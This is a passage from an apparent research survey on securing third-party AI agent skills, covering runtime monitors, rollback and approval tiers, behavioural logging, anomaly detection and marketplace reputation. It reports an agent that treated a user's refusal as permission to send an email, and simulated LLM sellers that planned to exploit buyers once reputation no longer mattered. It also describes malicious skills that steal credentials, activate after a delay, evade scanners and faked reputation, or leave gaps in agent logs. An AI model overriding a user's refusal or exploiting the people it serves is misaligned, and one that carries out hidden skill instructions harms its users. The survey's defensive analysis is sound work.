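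This suits untrusted skills well, because a skill's author can't influence the initial list. But a skill exists to add steps that the user didn't mention. If a report-writing skill needs to contact a charting service, Progent will treat that as an expansion, and someone has to decide whether the service is legitimate. Agents that use skills would probably need approval more often than 6% of the time.

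People also make mistakes when they write rules. *AgentSpec* tested whether a model could write them instead. For household robots, the rules written by OpenAI's o1 had 95.6% precision but only 71.0% recall, so few of the actions they blocked were safe, but they missed more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to Progent, whose guarantees hold only if its rules are correct and complete. The solver can prove that a list has not grown, but it cannot check whether the original list was right.

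A narrower set of rules is easier to get right. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a monitor that checks only outgoing network transfers. It compares the recipient, content and amount of each transfer with requirements approved in advance, which the skill's text can't alter. In the team's tests, it missed no malicious skills and blocked no benign ones. It would stop the file organiser from sending credentials to an unapproved address, but it wouldn't prevent the report-writing skill's local deletions.

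The rules also need protection from the skill they restrict. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) presents a guard that is itself a skill, so it works in Claude Code and OpenClaw without changes to either. It instructs the agent to judge each risky action against the user's task and to ask for confirmation where necessary. The guard is easy to install, but the model that has to enforce its instructions also reads those of a hostile skill. A guard inside the agent doesn't meet the requirement in Schneider's analysis that the monitored program be unable to alter the monitor.

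A company should write its own rules for credentials, payments, deletions and outgoing data, and add a skill's rules only where they are stricter. The company's rules would limit the damage from a malicious skill, and the skill author's rules would catch mistakes that only someone familiar with the task could anticipate.

### Blocking, rollback and human approval

Once a monitor finds a violation, blocking the call is the simplest response and leaves nothing to undo, but a false alarm can stop legitimate work. The monitor also has to distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. If it treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it will reject every later action in the run, even harmless ones. Ferrando recommends keeping the attempt in the log but judging the next request by what has actually happened. Resetting the monitor instead would be dangerous because it could erase the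 record that the user had withdrawn an earlier approval.

Rollback lets the agent act and restores the earlier state if something goes wrong. This suits edits to local files, because the system can hold the changes in a buffer or keep a saved copy. Metere calls an action reversible if the system can restore the earlier state without anyone else's cooperation. Sending an email, publishing a post and paying an invoice are not reversible under this definition. Rollback would restore the deleted reports if someone noticed the deletion before the saved copy expired, but it can't undo the theft of a password.

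Human approval can handle cases where the right answer depends on what the user wants. The approval must come from the user, not from the agent's account of the conversation. In *No Attack Required*, an agent took a user's refusal as permission to send an email. A monitor that accepted only a confirmation recorded by the user interface would have prevented this.

Metere argues that people who have to approve every irreversible action soon approve everything without reading it, though he offers no measurements. He proposes tying approvals to a verification level that the operator assigns to each skill before a session and that can't rise during it.

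| Level | Evidence about the skill | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Always |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined it and vouches for its list of capabilities | When the action is not on the list |
| Tested | It has also passed test runs with agents prompted to be destructive | When the action is not on the list |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that it stays within its list | When the action is not on the list |

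This would focus people's attention on the skills that nobody has examined, which is sensible, but in cases of delayed activation it removes human approval where it is most needed. Suppose the report-writing skill lists deleting old reports among its capabilities and passes its tests in March. On 1 May the system will approve the deletions automatically because they are on the list.

The tested level adds a check that every recorded change matches an approved action in the log, and vice versa. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check detected every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. These were faults that the check detects by definition, such as a change with no matching approval. The May deletions would pass the check, since the system approved them, carried them out and logged them correctly. Metere acknowledges that the check doesn't examine whether the content of an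 approved action was right.

A safer version would let a verification level reduce approvals only for actions that the system can reverse or that stay within a small limit. The report-writing skill could then delete a few files without asking, since the system would keep copies for a month, but it would need approval to delete the whole archive or send it elsewhere. The limit would have to apply across sessions, or the skill could remove the archive a few files at a time.

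## Behavioural logs and comparison across many runs

A skill that removes an archive a few files at a time may not break a rule in any single session. Detecting the pattern requires a behavioural log, a stored record of what a skill and its agent did. A runtime monitor compares each action with rules written beforehand, whereas a log keeps the action itself, so people can later investigate questions that nobody had thought of when it happened. However, they usually find the answer only after the harm has occurred.

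*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where a log would have helped. The system runs an agent in a virtual machine, records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts, and checks the record against fixed rules. It was tested on five attacks, each delivered through a skill. The agent ran the malicious script in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules flagged 14 of these. In the other four, a backdoor added the attacker's server to a project's list of places to send its code. This broke no rule and would do no harm until the agent next sent code there. A company that had logged the change could search its logs for the server's address once somebody discovered it, and find every affected machine.

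### Four layers of record

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent messages | The request, the plan and the agent's stated reasons | Anything the agent doesn't report |
| Tool calls | Each operation the agent requested, with its inputs and result | What a script does after it starts |
| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including by scripts | The reason for an action |
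| Network traffic | Which hosts the machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent | Local harm such as deletions, and usually the content, because of encryption |

Bühler and colleagues give the example of an altered citation-checking skill. The tool-call log contains a single command that finished without an error, but the operating-system record shows a program opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an outside server.

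But the operating-system record doesn't show whether the program opened the key because of the skill, the user's request or the model's own choice. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that most logging tools work inside the agent, where that context exists. A smaller group records from outside, and few tools combine the two. AgentSight, one attempt to combine them, records both system activity and the agent's exchanges with its model, so it can match an action to the message that led to it.

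Recording system calls doesn't seem to slow agents much. Bühler and colleagues found no significant difference in running time in any of 12 comparisons, although with ten runs per condition they could have detected only a large one.

### Linking an action to a skill version

After an incident, an investigator needs to know which version of which skill was active and what the user asked for. Claude Code can export events to a company's own log server using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Anthropic's documentation lists what the events contain.

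| Question | Information in the exported events |
|---|---|
| Which skill was active? | Its name and source, but by default a placeholder replaces the name of a third-party skill |
| Which version? | No version or hash for a skill, though some plugins (packages that can contain skills) have a version number |
| Which request led to the action? | An identifier that all events from one request share |
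| What did the agent run? | The tool's name, plus the command itself if someone has turned on an optional setting |
| Who allowed it? | Whether the decision came from the user, a hook (an automatic script) or the settings, but not which setting |
| In what order did things happen? | The time, and a sequence number that can restart when a session resumes |

For detecting delayed activation, the most serious gap in the logs is the missing skill version. An attacker can alter a skill without changing its name, as in the Paperclip campaign, and users receive the new files on different days. A log that records only names would therefore group harmless runs with harmful ones. The agent could fix this by logging the bundle's content hash each time it loads a skill, along with hashes of any packages and pages it fetches.

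The common standard may eventually help, but it isn't finished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", and Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, found no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, but the version doesn't identify which skills the agent loaded.

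### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them, so it can catch kinds of harm that a search for known ones would miss. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-step method for agents that do one job, such as directing a clinic's patients to the right department.

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records every tool call, with its inputs, output and position in the sequence. TraceAegis doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
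2. From normal runs, TraceAegis works out which tools come first. The clinic agent looks up symptom keywords (A1) and analyses the patient's description (A2) before it consults any department. The departments can come in any order, so TraceAegis puts them on the same level.
3. It splits each run into small units. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might produce the run A1 → A2 → B → M, where B is orthopaedics and M is psychiatry. The units are A1 → A2 → B and A1 → A2 → M, so a later run that consults psychiatry first will still look normal.
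4. A language model summarises the circumstances in which each unit occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
5. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, such as a department consulted before the keyword lookup. If all the units are familiar, it checks their circumstances, and would flag a run that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

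Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence in the wrong circumstances. Using DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs, compared with 77.7% and 75.7% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. With Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model, TraceAegis caught 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs. When runs were not split into units, the F1 score on the clinic runs fell from 0.965 to 0.756. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies.

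TraceAegis's false-alarm rate would be a problem in everyday use. Its precision, recall and accuracy for the clinic are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs that produced about 10 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. If only one run in 1,000 were harmful, TraceAegis would raise about 35 false alarms for each harmful run it caught.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for skills. Lan and Xiao say TraceAegis differs from their own system because it looks for anomalies in traces and doesn't probe third-party skills. The clinic agent follows much the same steps every day, but a general-purpose agent may use a skill for very different tasks.

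Delayed activation should be one of the easier cases to detect, because the skill's later behaviour departs from its harmless history. Harm that follows a familiar pattern is harder to detect. If the file organiser has been sending out .json files since its first day, the software will learn to treat that as normal, and the sequence of calls won't change when the file is auth.json. Legitimate updates can cause false alarms, since a new version may do new things for good reasons.

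Some detectors from 2026 raise fewer false alarms. *Skynet* (2026) reports 100% recall with 0.89% false positives on two agent benchmarks. It also found that rival trace-based detectors became less accurate on runs unlike those they were built for, which would happen often with skills. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run. For example, an agent that skips a backup may produce an otherwise ordinary trace. *OpenClawBench* (2026) labels anomalies in real runs of OpenClaw agents, which is closer to how people use skills, but those agents were working on benchmark tasks.

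No published study appears to have tested whether behavioural logs can detect delayed activation in deployed skills. Pandey and colleagues leave monitoring after installation to future work, including whether it would find harmful actions that a sandbox run misses.

### Comparing versions, machines and users

A single trace can't show that a skill acts differently elsewhere, which is why rules about such differences are hyperproperties. Pooled logs supply the other traces. The pattern of harm across them can also point to a cause:

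- If harm starts on each machine on the day it receives version 1.1, the update is the likely cause.
- If it starts everywhere on the same day, whatever the version, the cause is probably a date condition or something online that changed.
- If it occurs only on machines with a certain program, the skill or the agent is probably responding to that program.
- If it occurs only with one model, that model may be reading an instruction differently.

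Bühler and colleagues offer a way to measure how much two runs differ. For each run, they count the commands, files and hosts that the agent used and convert the counts to shares. Let p_a(r) be the share of run a's activity that involves resource r, such as the share of its network connections that went to one host. The similarity of runs a and b is then

Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

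where both sums cover every resource that appears in either run. They calculate this separately for commands, files and hosts and take the average. Identical shares give a similarity of 1, and runs with nothing in common give 0. In a test on 77 tasks with three models, repeated runs of one task were more similar than sets that included another task in 92.2% of comparisons.

However, this score would probably miss a single harmful act. One run of the citation task made 175 connections to three hosts. If an otherwise identical run also made one connection to an attacker's server, the two would have a host similarity of 175/177, or 0.99. Three real runs of that task, all harmless, had lower host similarities, between 0.67 and 0.79. An analyst would do better to list the hosts and files that appear only in the suspicious runs.

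Such a list still has to exclude routine actions. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that the effects of a faulty skill tend to recur across runs, but so do ordinary steps such as reading files. It therefore compares how often an action occurs in failed and successful runs. For example, reading a settings file in 18 of 20 harmful runs and 900 of 1,000 harmless ones is routine, but contacting a certain host in 18 of the harmful runs and 5 of the harmless ones is worth investigating.

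Wang, Sun and colleagues found that converting logs from different agents to a common format doesn't guarantee that the same entry means the same thing in each. One agent may log a file read as a special operation and another as a shell command, so an apparent difference between users in the pooled logs may only be a difference between their agents.

### A fault on one machine in 1,000

Suppose a skill runs on 20,000 machines and misfires once on one machine in 1,000. Each user has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A pooled log from all the machines would contain about 20 misfires.

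Relying on complaints would be risky. If each affected user had a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the problem, the publisher could expect one report but would have a 36% chance of receiving none.

Anyone using a pooled log has to separate the misfires from false alarms. The assumptions behind the table are that a detector flags every misfire, that machines share their logs at random, and that seeing a pattern takes at least three recorded misfires.

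| Machines that share logs | Expected misfires | Chance of at least three | False alarms at a 1% rate | False alarms at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (100%) | 20 | over 99.9% | 200 | 20 |
| 10,000 (50%) | 10 | 99.7% | 100 | 10 |
| 2,000 (10%) | 2 | 32% | 20 | 2 |
| 200 (1%) | 0.2 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 |

A lower reporting rate reduces true and false alarms in the same proportion, so the share of alarms that are correct does not depend on how many machines take part. That share is about 9% when the false-positive rate is 1% and 50% when it is 0.1%.

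Even with 200 false alarms, an analyst could find the cause from the full log. Suppose all 20 affected machines have a program that is installed on one machine in 20. The false alarms are unrelated to the program, so about 10 of them would come from the 1,000 machines that have it. With the 20 real failures added, the log would show about 30 alarms from those machines instead of 10. Chance would produce such an excess less than once in a million times, so the finding would still be credible even if the analyst had checked thousands of possible causes.

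If only a tenth of the machines reported, the log would show about three alarms, compared with one expected by chance. Three or more alarms would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so an analyst who checked many programs would find several false leads this strong.

Pooled logs come from a non-random sample of machines. Companies that handle valuable credentials may be the least willing to share theirs. If a skill did harm only on those companies' machines, a pooled log could cover most users and still show no harm.

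### Separating the skill from the agent

An action in the log may have nothing to do with the skill. In Pandey and colleagues' control runs, the agent used the shell and read environment variables even without the skill. Because most listings had no control run, the researchers excluded any process or tool name that appeared in at least half of all listings, along with four programs that belong to the agent. This filter removes the agent's most common actions, but it keeps its rarer ones and would also remove anything that most skills do.

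Running the same task with and without the skill, as SkillSentry does, gives a better baseline. Suppose an agent uses the shell in every run, but reads a credential file in 8% of runs with the skill and 1% without it. The skill then accounts for none of the shell use, but raises the rate of credential reads by about seven percentage points.

A control can also isolate one part of a skill. Bühler and colleagues removed the instruction that led the agent to the malicious script but left the script in the folder. None of their 25 control runs raised an alert, so the instruction led the agent to do harm. *Demystifying Agent Skills* added a third condition, in which the agent received notes from earlier runs that had not been turned into a skill. This condition shows whether an effect comes from the information or from packaging it as a skill.

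Controls are harder to arrange in live use. If the first run has already sent an email, for example, testers can't repeat the request without the skill. They could compare the run with those of people who don't use the skill, but people choose a skill because they have a certain kind of task, so the two groups already differ. A company could instead give the skill to a randomly chosen half of the employees who do similar work. Any lasting difference between the halves would then probably be due to the skill.

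An installed skill may also go unused. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which every run passed its tests. In 14 of these combinations, the agent ignored some or all of the skill's files in at least one run. A failure rate should therefore count only the runs in which the agent opened the skill, or it will make the skill look safer than it is.

### Short, altered and missing logs

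Investigators can trace delayed activation only if the logs go back far enough. Suppose a reviewer approves the report-writing skill on 1 March and it starts deleting reports on 1 May. If a user notices the loss on 10 May and the company keeps logs for 30 days, the logs begin on 10 April. They show the deletions, but not who installed the skill or whether it behaved differently in March. Credential theft is even harder to trace, because the thief may not use the credentials until the record of the theft has been deleted.

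Keeping everything for years would be expensive and intrusive. A company could delete full commands and messages after a month but keep a short record for much longer, listing the bundle's hash, the dates of installation and use, and the hosts contacted.

The agent may be able to alter a log on the user's machine, because it runs with the user's permissions. Sending each event promptly to another server protects the events already sent. If that server is open to the internet, Anthropic advises companies using Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, to use a credential that can only send events. Each record can also include a hash of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain of hashes. Neither method helps if the agent records something false or records nothing.

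Missing logs are probably a more common problem than altered ones. Claude Code exports nothing until someone turns the feature on. Even then, a project's settings file can turn off a type of record unless the company has locked that setting centrally. Orca Security showed that a harmless-looking skill could lead the agent to install a malicious one without leaving any trace in the marketplace's telemetry. A company should therefore compare the machines that have a skill with those that send events, and investigate any unexplained absence of events.

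Little of this evidence exists for the known incidents. Orca Security and AIR knew which machines they had reached only because their own test skills reported back. The number of people harmed by the Paperclip skills remains unknown.

### The privacy cost of pooling

The details that would reveal harm are often private. By default, Claude Code leaves the user's prompts and the agent's commands out of the events it exports. If the file organiser sent auth.json to an outside address, the default log would contain a placeholder for the skill's name and a record of a successful tool call. The log would be the same for a user whose folder held only weather data, so pooling 20,000 such logs wouldn't reveal the problem.

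A log that leaves out content can still identify people. Current versions of Cowork omit prompts and commands by default, but their events include the paths of the folders a user connects, and a folder name can reveal a client or a medical condition. For companies that use Anthropic's service directly, the events also include the user's email address.

One compromise is for each machine to classify its own events and share only the categories. It could report the bundle's hash and that the agent read a credential file and then contacted a new host, without naming the file or the user. These reports would be enough to detect the file organiser, provided that someone had already defined those categories. The compromise loses part of a log's main advantage, because an analyst can't later search for a detail that no machine shared.

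Adding random noise protects users better but hides rare events. In one standard scheme, each machine sends its true answer half the time and a random yes or no otherwise. An analyst can correct for the random answers to estimate the total, but with 20,000 machines the estimate would typically be off by about 120, too much to detect 20 misfires. A company investigating its own machines can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the details in-house and limiting who may read them. It would then have only its own runs to compare, and at the same misfire rate, a company with 500 machines would expect an average of only 0.5 misfires.

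## Reputation signals and their limits

A company with 500 machines records too few runs of a skill to learn much from its own logs, so it will probably rely on what others know about the skill. Marketplaces offer this knowledge as reputation signals, which are evidence from a skill's history, publisher or other users rather than from the present run. These signals are free to consult and may summarise experience on thousands of machines, but they may also relate to an older version or a previous owner, or come from fake users.

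### Five signals

| Signal | Evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity (stars, installs, downloads) | People or programs chose the skill | Whether anyone checked what it did |
| Publisher identity and age | Somebody has kept this account for some time | Who controls it today, and with what intentions |
| Signatures and attestations | The holder of a key approved exactly these files, or a statement about them | Whether the files are safe |
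| Scan badges | A named scanner found nothing on a certain date | Anything the scanner can't detect, and any later change |
| Reports of observed behaviour | A user or monitor recorded the skill doing something | Whether the report is genuine and applies to other machines and versions |

Popularity is easy to fake. In one malware campaign that Check Point Research investigated, fake accounts probably produced the stars, forks (copies of a repository), ratings and downloads. Publishers can also pay to attract real users. AIR promoted its test skill with an Instagram ad, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

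Publisher identity can be strong evidence, but only for a few skills. In the registry *Skilldex* (2026), maintainers assign the "verified" tier by hand, and only to skills that Anthropic officially publishes. All other skills are in the "community" tier, which is open to anyone with a GitHub account. Users can install skills from either tier. The verified label is hard to fake, but it doesn't help users choose among community skills. An account's age is weaker evidence, because an attacker can create an account and wait. In February 2026, ClawHub required publishers to have a GitHub account at least one week old.

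A signature shows where the files came from and that nobody has altered them, but they may still be unsafe, because a malicious publisher can sign malware, and so can anyone who steals an honest publisher's key. An attestation is a signed statement about the files, such as a list of what they can do, and its reliability depends on how well the signer checked them.

A scan badge reports the result of one check. On skills.sh, the page for *pentest-ai-agents* (2026) shows that Snyk's 18 May audit found insecure credential handling and a suspicious download address. The skill's name suggests a tool for testing defences, so its users may want the behaviour Snyk flagged. At Snyk's recall and false-positive rate in *MalSkillBench*, a pass would lower the probability that a skill is malicious only from 5% to about 3.7%. Three passes from equally informative scanners with independent errors would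 lower it to 2%.

Of these signals, only reports of observed behaviour directly concern what a skill did. The Hacker News reported in February that ClawHub lets signed-in users flag a skill and hides any skill with more than three separate reports. Four accounts can therefore hide a competitor's harmless skill, and a harmful one stays visible until a fourth user reports it. Favourable reports can also be false. Check Point Research found "safe" comments and benign votes on VirusTotal for some of the malicious files in the campaign it studied.

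### From past conduct to future conduct

A user who trusts a skill because of its reputation makes three assumptions:

1. People have observed the skill's past conduct, and it was harmless.
2. The same publisher and the same code will act next time.
3. The conduct will continue under the conditions of the next run.

A skill's reputation is less reliable when its users are fake or nobody reads its logs, because people may not have observed how it behaves. The code can also change through an update, as in the Paperclip campaign, and the publisher can change if the account is sold or stolen.

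Delayed activation undermines the assumption that a skill will keep behaving as it has, even if the publisher and every byte of the bundle stay the same. If the report-writing skill that starts deleting reports on 1 May has 50,000 satisfied users in April, all of them have used it while the date condition was false. Their good experience in April is therefore almost no evidence of how the skill will behave in May.

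Popularity is better evidence against context-dependent failure, because many users run a skill on different machines and with different requests. If a failure affects one machine in 100, the chance that it affects none of 1,000 randomly chosen machines is less than 0.01%. But someone still has to notice the harm and report it, and an install count doesn't show whether anyone did.

A good record on one kind of task may also be poor evidence about another. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied trust scores that rate an agent separately for each kind of task and borrow evidence from related tasks when its record is thin. With one related task, the score is

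T = (n₁o₁ + βn₂o₂) / (n₁ + βn₂)

Here n₁ and o₁ are the number of runs and the average result on the task in question, n₂ and o₂ are the same for the related task, and β is the weight given to evidence from the related task. If the agent has never tried the task in question, n₁ is zero and β cancels out. T then equals o₂ for any β above zero, so the agent's reputation on the related task carries over in full.

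In one of Xia and Wang's tests, an attacker exploited this with a perfect record on an easy task. The average gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a 0-to-1 scale. Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct record limited the attack but didn't eliminate it. The study concerned agents, but a marketplace would make the same mistake if it trusted a new skill for managing cloud logins because its publisher had ten harmless text-formatting skills.

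### Popularity and threat rates

Pandey and colleagues compared popularity with the results of their scans. They used stars as the measure on SkillsMP and downloads on ClawHub.

| Marketplace | Share of listings with | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | Any sign of malicious intent | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| SkillsMP | Risk from what the skill can do | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
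| ClawHub | Any sign of malicious intent | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| ClawHub | Risk from what the skill can do | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |

On SkillsMP, the threat rate shows no trend with popularity. On ClawHub it falls at each step, but Pandey and colleagues consider only the difference between the least and most popular skills reliable. They conclude that popularity is not a safety signal on either marketplace.

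That may be slightly too strict for ClawHub. The band sizes imply about 59, 15 and 10 listings with a threat, and under a standard test for trend, a decline like this would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the test treats listings as independent, and some publishers have many. ClawHub might also scrutinize popular skills more closely and remove harmful ones sooner, which could explain the decline. The threats are also unconfirmed, and the study left out the most popular skills.

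Even if the decline is real, popular skills can still expose more people to threats. Choosing a skill from ClawHub's top band instead of its bottom band would roughly halve the chance of a threat. But if the top-band skill has ten times as many users, the expected number of people exposed is more than four times as high.

The share of risky listings rises with popularity on both sites, presumably because skills that do more attract more users. A popular skill is therefore more likely to be capable of serious damage if an update, a new owner or a dormant condition makes it harmful.

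### The TrojanPony campaign

On 26 November 2026, AIR disclosed a malware campaign it calls TrojanPony. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. The copies worked like the originals but also installed a program that stole passwords and access keys from Windows computers.

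Four of the five signals gave false reassurance:

- *Popularity.* Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, which AIR suspects someone inflated, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *速查* (2026).
- *Scan badges.* On 29 November, skills.sh still listed a fake copy of the skill ponytail with passes from Gen Digital, Socket and Snyk, as Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.
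- *Publisher identity.* The attacker used a stolen access token to add the malware to 20 repositories that belonged to a real developer, including one with 3,300 stars.
- *Signatures.* The malware kit included a genuine program from an unrelated project. Its signature was valid, but it didn't cover the other files in the kit.

There were also no reports of observed behaviour. IT之家 adds that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so the lack of warnings there was not evidence that they were safe.

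AIR counted 487 affected repositories on 26 November, including 413 forks of the malicious skills and 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI. The total is not a count of victims or of separate skills. The forks stayed online after the attacker's account disappeared, so removing an account may do little once others have copied its files. AIR has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone could check the three passes on a public page.

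The harm began when a user installed or first used a skill, so the passes were failures to detect immediate harm. A skill that waited for a set date to act would probably have been harder to catch. Zahn notes that the security company Trail of Bits had already bypassed the scanners on skills.sh in June, usually in less than an hour.

### Cheap names and fake crowds

Reputation is supposed to discourage bad conduct because offenders damage their own standing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when offenders can return under a new name. If people trusted newcomers as much as established members, anyone could cheat, change names and lose nothing. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a record.

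Honest newcomers bear this burden as well. Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population whose members meet at random, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no stable arrangement in this model can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept worse treatment at first. The operators of a skill marketplace that lets anyone open an account therefore can't expect to trust new publishers fully and still punish bad ones effectively.

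One party can also pose as a crowd by using many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal computing resources. Xia and Wang cite a related proof that no reputation formula can be Sybil-proof if it treats all participants alike.

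The best recent evidence comes from ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can list an AI agent or rate one. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. They found signs of coordinated fake identities among 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing those reviewers' ratings would leave 16% to 87% of rated agents with no valid rating.

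These shares may be somewhat too high, because the method groups accounts by who first funded them and could group unrelated customers of the same service. But the ratings are weak regardless of that method, since at least 98.7% of them on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task behind them. At the median, moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 took a single rating and cost between $0.0027 and $0.055.

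The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the rule applies to accounts, so an owner can rate the agent from another account. An agent's identity is also a transferable token, so someone could buy an agent together with its good record. Skill marketplaces work differently, but any that accept ratings from free accounts without evidence of use have the same basic problem.

### When betrayal pays

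Suppose a publisher earns $200 a month from a skill's good reputation, for example through paid support. Each month there is a 5% chance that this income ends for unrelated reasons. The value of continued trust is then

V = 200 + 200 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.95² + … = 200 / 0.05 = $4,000

The skill has 2,000 users, and one in 20 has credentials that a thief could sell for $50. One malicious update would bring in 100 × $50, or $5,000. A publisher who cares only about money comes out ahead by releasing it, even if everyone discovers it immediately and the publisher permanently loses the income from the skill.

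Betrayal is more attractive when a publisher can easily start again under a new name. If rebuilding the same income takes six months, the fresh start is worth 0.95⁶ × $4,000, or about $2,940, so the betrayal costs only $1,060 in lost income. If there is only an even chance that anyone traces the harm to the skill, the expected cost falls to $530.

Most publishers wouldn't steal even if it were profitable, but a good reputation can attract someone who would. An attacker could, for example, offer an honest owner $4,500 for an account that is worth less than that to the owner but would let the attacker steal more. A free skill that earns no income might sell for much less.

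*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested a similar incentive in a simulated market. When reputation was the only safeguard, every LLM seller planned to exploit buyers at the end of the simulation, when a bad reputation could no longer reduce its sales. The study measured plans, not completed thefts, and a fixed end makes exploitation unusually attractive. But a publisher who intends to disappear after one large theft has a similar incentive.

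### Tying reputation to a version

The most direct fix is to tie each signal to the content hash of the version it describes and start a new record after each update. The altered Paperclip skills would then have lost the install counts they gained while clean. Like hash checks, this doesn't catch changes to linked pages or a date condition that was there from the start.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a trust score for a skill s at version v:

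T(s, v) = w_p T_p + w_b T_b + w_c T_c + w_h T_h

A skill's score is a weighted sum of four ratings, which cover provenance, behaviour, community use and past security problems. Each rating lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Adding the ratings lets a good reputation offset bad behaviour. With equal weights, a signed and popular skill with a clean history could score 0.75 even if its behaviour rated 0. A malicious publisher could also get the highest rating for past problems by starting again under a new name with a clean record. A marketplace would do better to block any skill with confirmed harmful behaviour, whatever its other ratings.

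Resetting a skill's reputation after every update would often leave users with a version that has no record, even when the update fixed a security flaw. Most of the skills that Gao and colleagues followed changed at least once in a year. A marketplace could reset the code's record and keep the publisher's. That would be fairer to honest publishers, but an attacker who took over a publisher's account would still inherit its reputation.

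Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could sign a profile of what a specific version of a skill can do. A user could then check who made the assessment and which files it covered. They have not built or tested the system, and they stress that neither the signature nor the profile would guarantee that the assessor had found every possible behaviour.

### Staged release and costly identities

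Staged release gives an update to a small share of users first and to everyone else only if no problem appears. Suppose an update goes to 200 of 20,000 machines for a week. If it steals credentials from every machine it reaches, staged release limits the theft to 1% of machines, provided that someone is monitoring those 200. If it misfires on one machine in 1,000, the first group has only an 18% chance of including an affected machine. Staged release would also miss an update set to misbehave on a date after the last stage. No published study seems to have tested staged release for agent skills.

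Making identities harder or more expensive to obtain would discourage publishers from abandoning a bad reputation for a new name and from creating many fake accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate fake identities completely, but the certifying authority would have to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity. A refundable deposit is simpler. In the example above, if the publisher lost a $5,000 deposit after proven harm, the cost of betrayal would rise from $1,060 to $6,060, which is more than the $5,000 gain. However, the deposit would also exclude most people who publish free skills as a hobby.

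A reputation system based on payments can make fake customers expensive without requiring a deposit. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates online services through the customers they share with services a buyer already uses. Suppose a buyer has spent $10 with service P, and an attacker wants to promote a fake service F. The attacker creates an account that pays both services, and gets back the payments to F but not the payments to P. In the simplest version, F's score is the smallest of three amounts: the buyer's spending at P, the fake account's spending at P and the fake account's spending at F. A score of $5 therefore costs the attacker at least $5 in payments to P.

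Ramji and colleagues simulated attacks based on 66 million real payments and found that manipulating the rating cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, about 23 times as much as under a standard recommendation method. However, they tested how well the rating predicts a buyer's next choice, not whether that choice is safe. They also assume that the attacker controls none of the services a buyer already pays, which would be false if an attacker took over one of those services. Users usually copy skills without paying, so a skill marketplace would need some other hard-to-fake sign of real use before it could apply this rating.

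### Independent behaviour reports

A report of observed behaviour is most useful if it comes from someone the publisher doesn't control, identifies the exact version, and includes evidence from a log. For example, a company could sign a statement that it ran a specific bundle on 300 machines for 90 days and that lists the hosts the skill contacted. Ten such reports from known companies would be better evidence than 10,000 anonymous stars, though they would still describe only the conditions of those 90 days.

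Bad reports should count for more than good ones. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for groups of cooperating agents, calculates trust as α / (α + β), where α is the accumulated good evidence and β the bad. If both start at 1, trust after 98 harmless actions is 99/100, or 0.99. One confirmed harmful action would then lower trust to 0.98 if it counted the same as a harmless one, or to about 0.5 if it counted 100 times as much. The heavier weight makes a second harmful action harder, but the agent still has nearly full trust when it takes the first.

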